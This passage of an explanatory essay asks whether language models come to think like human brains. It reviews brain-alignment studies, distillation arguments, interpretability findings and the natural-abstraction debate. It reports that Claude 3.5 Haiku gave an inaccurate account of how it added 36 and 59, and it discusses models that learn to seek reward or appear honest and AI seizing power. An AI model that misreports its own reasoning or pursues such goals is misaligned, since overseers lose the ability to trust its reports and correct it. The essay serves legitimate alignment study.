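- The graph model represents a sentence as a network of concepts and the relations between them.
- The hybrid model labels each word's role, such as who acts and who is acted on, and compares the words in each role separately.

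When the researchers used all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with the language network, and the transformers did no better than the averaging model. Most pairs came from different groups and had few words in common, so they were easy to tell apart. The results were very different for the 918 pairs from the same group. Fodor and colleagues had also asked about 500 other people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning, which gives a comparison with behaviour:

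| Model | Match with the language network | Match with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word codes | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.683 |

A negative correlation means that sentences a model represents as more similar tend to produce less similar brain responses. The averaging model represents sentences with swapped roles as nearly identical, while the brain's responses to them are relatively different. Transformers show the same pattern to a lesser degree. All but one of the transformers that Fodor and colleagues tested had a negative correlation, including a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

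The transformers could identify who did what. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, a higher correlation than any model in the table achieved. The hybrid model also relied on GPT-4 to label the roles. So a language model can give human-like answers about a sentence's meaning even though transformer representations arrange sentences differently from the brain. One likely reason is that word identity accounts for much more of the activity than word order does, as the easy feature does in the network that Lampinen and colleagues describe.

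The study has weaknesses that make the size of the difference uncertain. The best match with the brain is only 0.070. People's similarity ratings, which should reflect meaning, barely correlated with the brain data for these pairs. Fodor and colleagues suggest that comparing so many similar pairs may have changed how people rated them. The graph model matched the visual cortex better than it matched the language network, so part of its score may come from how the sentences looked on the screen, although the ranking of the models stayed the same after a correction for this. The transformers are much older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reasonably presents the results as a difference in how models and brains organise meaning, but they don't show that current models fail to understand word order.

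### Training a model to mismatch the brain

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* changes how well models match the brain and observes the effect, whereas the studies above observe finished models or models in ordinary training. The researchers trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting the next word well on the same text. They then tested these models and otherwise similar ones that still matched the brain on more than 200 language tasks. The mismatched models did worse, especially on tasks involving meaning and grammar.

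This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that a model uses at least some of the features it shares with the brain. The researchers go further and conclude that matching the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. But a brain's response to a sentence contains information about the sentence's meaning and grammar, so training a model to remove whatever predicts that response would probably also remove some of the model's information about both. Training it to mismatch a linguist's detailed notes on the same sentences might do similar damage, but that would not show that the model had worked like the notes.

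### Films with sound and speech

People usually hear language while seeing and hearing other things, so newer studies combine several models to predict the brain's response to films. *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction* (2026) uses Llama 3.2 for the words, a speech model for the sound and V-JEPA 2 for the video. Together they supply 11,008 numbers for each moment, 6,144 of them from the text. The researchers leave the three models unchanged and train only the part that predicts the brain's response, so any information that helps the prediction must already be in the models.

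Earlier work summarised in *BAT-CLIP* (2026) found that speech models best explain activity in early auditory areas, while text models best explain activity in later language areas. *NeuroWorld* (2026) found that every pair of inputs predicted brain responses to films better than either input alone. Sound with video scored 0.272, text with video 0.270 and text with sound 0.256. The researchers conclude that sights and sounds provide most of the signal and that text adds to it. The first two scores are too close to support much on their own, but leaving out the video clearly lowered the score.

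These results are what we would expect if each model captures the regularities in its own kind of data. They somewhat support the prediction that models trained on more kinds of data will match the brain better. But combining models also gives the regression more inputs, which could improve the fit on its own. The combination also relies on three separately trained models to match different parts of the brain, so the results don't show that a single network has converged with the brain.

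### Models trained on brain waves

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Developers have begun to train foundation models on tens of thousands of hours of EEG recordings. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models converge with one another, using 14 models from five families and EEG recordings of six people watching three hours of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*.

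A model counted as better if its codes more accurately predicted standard properties of the EEG signal, such as its power at different frequencies. Within each family, the better models were more similar to models from other families, both in which moments they placed close together and in how they arranged the moments overall. The number of parameters did not consistently predict quality, so convergence seemed to depend on how well a model had captured the signal and not on its size alone.

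Waehner and colleagues then compared the EEG models with vision models that received the same scenes and language models that received descriptions of them. Brain activity and films both change gradually, which can create similarity without any shared content. To measure this effect, the researchers shifted one sequence in time relative to the other, so that each still changed gradually but the moments no longer matched. In one family of EEG models, larger models had higher raw similarity to a vision model, but the similarity of the mismatched sequences rose about as much. Without this control, the larger models would have seemed to be converging on a shared representation of the world.

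After the correction, better EEG models were more similar to language models in their overall arrangement, while the results for vision models were less consistent. How closely neighbours matched showed no consistent trend. Gröger and colleagues found the opposite pattern for vision and language models. The study covered only six people, 14 models and one television series, so it is too early to say which pattern is more general. EEG models also learn directly from brain recordings, so convergence among them is better evidence about structure in the recordings than about whether a model trained only on text comes to resemble a brain.

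## Whether training on human writing passes on human thinking and goals

Language models learn from text that human brains produced. If predicting that text well enough means recovering the process that produced it, a model could come to think like people even if learning about the same world would not have that effect. Human writing might also pass on human goals, because people write about what they want as well as what they see.

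### Text as the output of brains

Cannell's version of the argument, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, starts from distillation, which engineers already use to copy networks whose weights they can't see. Cannell applies it to people:

1. Training a network on the inputs and outputs of other networks produces a partial copy of what those networks compute.
2. Brains are neural networks, and the internet contains a vast record of their inputs and outputs.
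3. Developers train language models on that record.
4. Therefore language models are partial copies of human minds.

The human-like quirks that he cites as evidence include struggling to multiply numbers and being susceptible to flattery and priming.

Hammond reaches a similar conclusion through compression. With the steps spelled out, his argument is:

1. Predicting text well requires compressing it well.
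2. A description of the process that generates the text compresses it better than a collection of surface patterns does.
3. The process that generates human text is the brain's language networks.
4. Therefore, in the limit, a text predictor will reproduce what those networks do.

He expects a sudden change from memorising to reproducing, which he calls "grokking". In grokking, a network that has only memorised its examples starts to generalise, often after much more training. He cites brain recordings made while people listen to language, and TopoLM, a 2025 model trained to predict the next word while keeping the activity of neighbouring units similar. TopoLM developed clusters of units like those in the brain's language areas. But the researchers added the similarity requirement, so TopoLM is weak evidence that text alone leads to the brain's organisation.

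Text is a much poorer record of a writer than the one engineers normally use to distill a network. They can usually give the new network everything the original received, along with the probability the original gave to every possible answer. A language model gets only the word the writer chose, not the alternatives or what the writer was looking at, remembering or feeling. In 2021, Samuel Stanton and colleagues found that even with the fuller record, distilled networks often gave noticeably different predictions from the originals, including when they were large enough to match them exactly.

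Text also leaves out most of the steps that led to it. Someone who writes "17 × 24 = 408" may have multiplied in columns, added 340 and 68, used a calculator or copied the line from a book. A model can predict the line using any method that gives 408, and the line contains no evidence about which method the writer used. If two methods predict the same text equally well, more of that text doesn't change their relative odds, so only the prior can favor one of them. Hammond's argument therefore works only if the brain's method is the simplest one for a transformer as well as an efficient one for neurons. The argument is more convincing for thinking that people do on paper, such as proofs and step-by-step solutions, because the text records many of the steps.

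### Predicting writers and being one

A predictor of human text also has a different task from any human writer. Suppose that a fifth of the people who write about Australia are experts who always name Canberra as its capital, while everyone else writes "Sydney" half the time. If nothing is known about the writer, the best prediction gives "Sydney" a probability of 40 per cent. If an expert is 16 times as likely as a non-expert to have written the preceding paragraph, the odds that the writer is an expert rise from 1:4 to 4:1, and the probability of "Sydney" falls to 10 per cent. No single writer behaves like this, whereas the predictor has to know what each group writes and how to tell the groups apart.

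*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting human writing is harder than being a person. A writer can pick the primes 53 and 61, multiply them, and write "3233, 53, 61". To predict the second number, a model has to factorise the first, which quickly becomes infeasible as the primes get longer. A scientist writing a paper copies in the results of an experiment, but a model has to work out what the experiment would show. A person can spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict with a fixed amount of calculation for each word.

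A model that learns to predict human errors need not be prone to them. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes and make them on stage, though she may know the right answers herself. He concludes that because predicting human writing is different from being human, and harder, it would be surprising if a system that could do it thought the way people do.

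The conclusion is stronger than the examples support. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the examples show what the training task is, not what kind of system it produces. The commenter added that the difference between the tasks is relevant to whether the thinking differs, but their difficulty is not. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that people are predictors in the same sense, since brains learn partly by predicting upcoming sensory input, yet nobody concludes that a person planning a holiday is just predicting sensations.

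Yudkowsky is right that training on human writing doesn't limit a model to human-level ability, and that predicting an error is different from being error-prone. But modelling how people think may still be the simplest way to predict much of what they write. Experiments on a particular model's internals could show how far it does this.

### Rewarding results

Most current models also go through reinforcement learning after they learn to predict text. They produce answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward might come from a program that checks whether a solution is correct, or from another model that judges whether a reply is helpful. It doesn't depend on whether a person would have reached the answer in the same way.

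A common form of this training rewards good results but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If π₀(y) is the original probability of a response y, r(y) its reward, and β the strength of the penalty, the best new probabilities are

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the text predictor as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem by a human-like method 99 per cent of the time and by an unfamiliar one 1 per cent of the time. The human-like method succeeds on 60 per cent of problems and the unfamiliar one on 90 per cent. If each method's reward is its success rate, the ideal model uses the unfamiliar method about 17 per cent of the time when β is 0.1 and about 80 per cent when β is 0.05. With no penalty, it stops using the human-like method.

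Human writing still matters here, because training can only reinforce methods that the model sometimes tries. Hammond similarly suggests that learning from human text makes later training more likely to produce other brain-like functions. That is plausible for light training on helpfulness, which changes the model only a little. It becomes less plausible as developers put more of their effort into rewarding results, especially in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer without reference to how people would have found it.

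### How a model added 36 and 59

The best-known example of a model that uses human words but works by an unfamiliar method comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, calculated 36 + 59. They built a stand-in for the model out of "features", units that are easier to interpret than the original neurons. They followed the features that led to the answer, then changed some of them in the real model to check their account.

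The model worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the sum, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get roughly 92. The other computed only the last digit, but exactly, combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get 5. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the model had not used it. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation is that the model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but learned to do sums through whatever internal steps training happened to produce.

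The same features appeared in places where a human writer would do no arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for adding 6 and 9 helped the model predict the year 1995, because the volume number plus 1959 gives the year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's point that a predictor may have to calculate something that the writer just looked up.

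The example is limited evidence about brains. It shows that the model's method differs from the one in textbooks, but people doing mental arithmetic also estimate and recall memorised sums, and nobody has traced 36 + 59 through a human brain in comparable detail. Psychologists have also known since the 1970s that people give confident but wrong accounts of how they reached a decision, so the model could resemble people in describing its own method incorrectly. The tracing technique gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

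### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, describes a method that is harder to imagine a person using. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turned August into 8, added 6 to get 14, and turned 14 into February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have found the answer by moving halfway round.

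Like the small networks that learned modular addition, it did the sum by placing each number on several circles at once. A number's position on a circle shows its remainder after division by the circle's period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses 6 + 8 as an example:

| Period of the circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
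| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The number 14 has these three remainders, and circles with longer periods can distinguish it from 4 or 24. A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one part of one layer, performed these additions both for ordinary sums and for problems about months, weekdays and hours.

Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving activity from one question to another. When they inserted the activity for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer "14". They also took activity from month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October. Inserted into a sum, this activity still produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases. The model could often add the numbers but failed to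 convert the result into a month.

This leads to an odd pattern of errors. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the same model was always right when the starting month's number plus the number of months to add came to 12 or less, but answered only 36.3 per cent of all the questions correctly, with sums of up to 96. A person who can count through a calendar would take longer on the longer questions but would not suddenly fail after December. The failure itself is poor evidence about leading models, which are far larger and can write out intermediate steps.

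The model used periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit counting in tens, even for months and weekdays, whose natural periods are 12 and 7. It probably learned these periods from the way people write numbers. Training on text can therefore pass on a human convention to a model's internal code without teaching the model to calculate the way people do.

### Mistakes that models share with people

Everyday reasoning gives more support to distillation. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People often chose "warmer", although the soup is not on the stove. They also found it harder to reason about standing north or south of a painting than of a city, though the geometry is the same.

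People got 71 per cent of the answers right. The model that best matched their pattern of errors, a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, got 61 per cent. Its results correlated at 0.89 with people's across 22 combinations of problem type and question format. A second group of people, who answered the same questions twice, tended to repeat their mistakes, so the errors weren't just lapses of attention.

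More accurate models were less human-like. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent, but both predicted people's answers less well. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that rarely makes mistakes can't share most of ours. Still, better models do not keep getting closer to the human function, as the studies of reading times and image recognition also found. We would expect this from Yudkowsky's actress analogy and from training models to produce correct results.

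Studdiford and Lupyan also changed the activity of neurons inside models. Neurons that responded to a problem's specific content, such as whether it mentioned a city or a painting, contributed more to the match between models and people than neurons that responded to its abstract structure. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. The evidence is direct for the models but indirect for people, because the researchers could not change the activity of people's neurons.

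Some mistakes that people and AI models share do not come from human text. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the researchers had a language model make small edits to a program for the correct rule, and kept the edited programs that reproduced the answer exactly. They found such programs for about half of the 6,261 different human errors, and for a similar share of errors by reasoning models.

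People's wrong rules were usually too simple. For one set of puzzles, the programs that reproduced human errors were 19 per cent shorter than the correct programs. The researchers applied the same editing procedure to correct answers and found that editing alone accounted for only 5 percentage points of this. Many wrong rules also worked for some of the examples, most often the first ones shown. The models also produced oversimplified and partial rules, to an extent that varied with their reasoning effort.

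These errors support the idea that people and models share a bias towards simplicity, but they don't show where the models got it. Any learner with limited time and a simplicity prior might stop at a short rule that fits most of the evidence, even without training on human writing. Better evidence for distillation would be a mistake that has no such general explanation and that disappears when researchers remove human writing from the training data. The method also looks only for programs close to the correct one, so the other half of the errors may be less alike.

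The most direct attempt at distilling human behaviour is Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices better than models psychologists had designed for the individual experiments. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that this makes Centaur a unified model of behaviour but not a model of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a task used to study how people learn from rewards, and concludes that Centaur's outputs resemble people's but that the model departs considerably from the constraints proposed by theories of human learning. Those theories may be wrong about people, but predicting people's choices accurately still doesn't show that a model uses the same process to reach them.

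### One model of the world, many possible goals

Suppose that distillation and a shared world together gave an AI system exactly our beliefs. It could still act very differently. An ideal agent chooses the action with the highest expected value:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

P is the agent's model of the world, and U is how much it wants each outcome. Two agents might agree that opening a dam will save the crops downstream and kill the fish in the reservoir. The agent that cares more about the crops will open it, and the one that cares more about the fish will keep it shut. More data about dams can improve P for both agents, but it won't make them agree about U.

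Cannell accepts that even ideal agents, such as versions of AIXI with different rewards, could have identical models of the world and still fight each other.

He is more hopeful about language models, because human writing contains plans and judgements about what is good as well as facts. A model that learns to continue human trains of thought could pick up the values in them, and developers could influence those values by choosing the training text. He claims only that this defeats the argument that AI will be unaligned by default, and does not claim that AI will be aligned by default.

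Human writing expresses all kinds of people's goals, including those of swindlers and fictional murderers. According to Hammond, a model trained only to predict text can produce endless characters, and later training selects a fairly consistent one. That training, along with the text, determines which character is selected and how firmly. Hammond also suggests that reinforcement learning could lead AI systems to develop something like pain and pleasure, since these evolved as an efficient way to keep animals pursuing their goals. If so, AI systems might share a mechanism of motivation with people but have different goals.

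A model could understand a value without having it, as a con artist understands honesty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants this in an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he thinks that learning human concepts early in training makes them more likely to shape a model's motives. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but left us with other aims. Carlsmith points out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made it their goal. A language model, however, learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before developers start to reward them. This makes it easier to aim training at the right concept, though training could still give the model the goal of getting reward or appearing honest.

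### Whether AI models share our concepts

We can aim a model at the right concept only if the model has something close to it. Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI describes AI thought as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", with concepts that would not translate into human ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth identifies this as his main disagreement with Yudkowsky. He favours the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that there are short summaries of the world that are useful in many situations, and that many different kinds of mind will find them. The standard example is the temperature of a gas, a single number that sums up the motion of its molecules and predicts a great deal about it.

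Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent. If it were true, he would find a 99 per cent chance of doom reasonable, because a faithful description of a human concept might then be extremely long in the AI's internal language. A learner with a simplicity prior initially treats a concept that takes 900 bits more to state than a rival as 2^900 times less likely. A person's yes-or-no judgement supplies at most one bit of information on average, and none if the two concepts agree about the case, so developers would need a great many well-chosen judgements to teach the right concept.

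Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is milder than his list. He expects AIs and humans to share some concepts for predicting the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less agreement about actions and what things can be used for, and least about concepts that depend on how the thinker works. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because ease isn't in the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. He puts human values in this last group, along with "corrigibility", the willingness to accept correction.

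Other participants in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* answered that an AI which has to predict people needs concepts for their values even if it doesn't share them. Bushnaq added that this includes values people profess but don't live up to, since people use these to understand themselves. He noted that someone predicting students' mistakes on a math test does better if they know the right answers. This is a good reason to expect an advanced text predictor to represent human values somewhere, but it doesn't give reason to expect it to act on them. Yudkowsky suspected that most of the disagreement was about whether anyone can reliably make an AI act on a chosen concept. Wentworth replied that he also did not expect ordinary training to do this.

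*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position between these. It proposes that learners develop similar concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments, and that the similarity may disappear when the design, the training or the use changes. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes separately because both have to swim fast. Octopuses and squid live in the same water but have very different bodies, partly because they have no spine. Nearly any learner should treat an apple as a single object, since a few numbers for its position and motion can replace about 10^25 numbers for its atoms, but a concept such as money or a promise needs an environment with people in it.

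The main example comes from adversarial images, such as an altered photograph of an apple that an ordinary network labels as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained networks on several resolutions of each image at once, and the changes needed to fool these networks made sense to people. For instance, an elephant image altered so that the network would label it a dinosaur had green skin and spikes. The training photographs alone had not been enough to produce the human concept, which also depended on designing the network to use several resolutions at once.

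Different evidence would favour each view:

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI concepts are alien | Translating everyday human concepts into a capable model's activity takes very long descriptions that fail on new cases | Short translations keep working on new cases |
| Natural abstractions | Models with different designs and senses, trained without human writing, find concepts that translate into ours | Such models predict equally well using concepts that do not translate |
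| Agreement fades from physical facts to self-reflection | Translations work well for objects, less well for actions, and worst for ideas such as effort | All three translate equally well |
| Convergence is real but contingent | Agreement on ordinary cases breaks down when researchers change the design, the objective or the strength of optimisation | Agreement survives all these changes |

Existing results count against the strongest version of the alien view. Researchers regularly find features in language models that people can interpret, although, as Carlsmith notes, they are more likely to notice and publish those. Agreement between vision and language models on broad categories fits both natural and contingent convergence. The effects of objectives and adversarial images favour the contingent view, at least for perception. We have much less evidence about moral concepts, and we can't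 use language models to cleanly test the natural abstraction hypothesis, because they learned those concepts from us.

Some replies to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* question whether it is a real alternative. One commenter argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, apply to practically every learner, so the concepts they produce would be natural in the original sense. The commenter still guessed that "good" is not such a concept. Another suggested that human ideas of good arose among social primates and might not occur to intelligent insects that live in colonies. An AI trained on human writing could still learn those ideas, but as facts about people.

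### What this means for AI alignment

If human concepts translate well into a model's concepts, developers can give instructions with some confidence about how the model will interpret them, and can look inside it for signs of deception. But if the translation holds only for familiar cases, these methods may appear to work and then fail in unfamiliar ones. For example, a learner that has seen only homes between 10 and 20 °C might conclude that warmer is always more comfortable. It would rank those homes exactly as people do, but if it controlled the heating and tried to maximize comfort, it would make a home unbearably hot.

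*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies this worry to the concept of goodness in Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model that some people consider unusually well-meaning. Claude's concept may match the human one in nearly every conversation and still differ in ways that matter once a powerful system tries to achieve as much good as possible. If so, heavier reinforcement learning and handing important decisions to AI systems because they have behaved well so far are both risky.

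Carlsmith agrees that slightly wrong goals could be disastrous if a very powerful system pursued them as hard as it could. He thinks developers should avoid building such a system and aim instead for AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power. The motives of that AI could be somewhat strange, as long as it behaves safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares it to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many uses even though adversarial images fool them. He also argues that people who treat bad behaviour by AI models as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

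The comparison with image classifiers is only partly reassuring, because a classifier doesn't search for images it gets wrong, while an agent pursuing a goal may search for actions its rules happen not to forbid. Carlsmith recognises this problem and accepts that strange motives make a system's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people, and would want to get out of that situation as quickly as possible.
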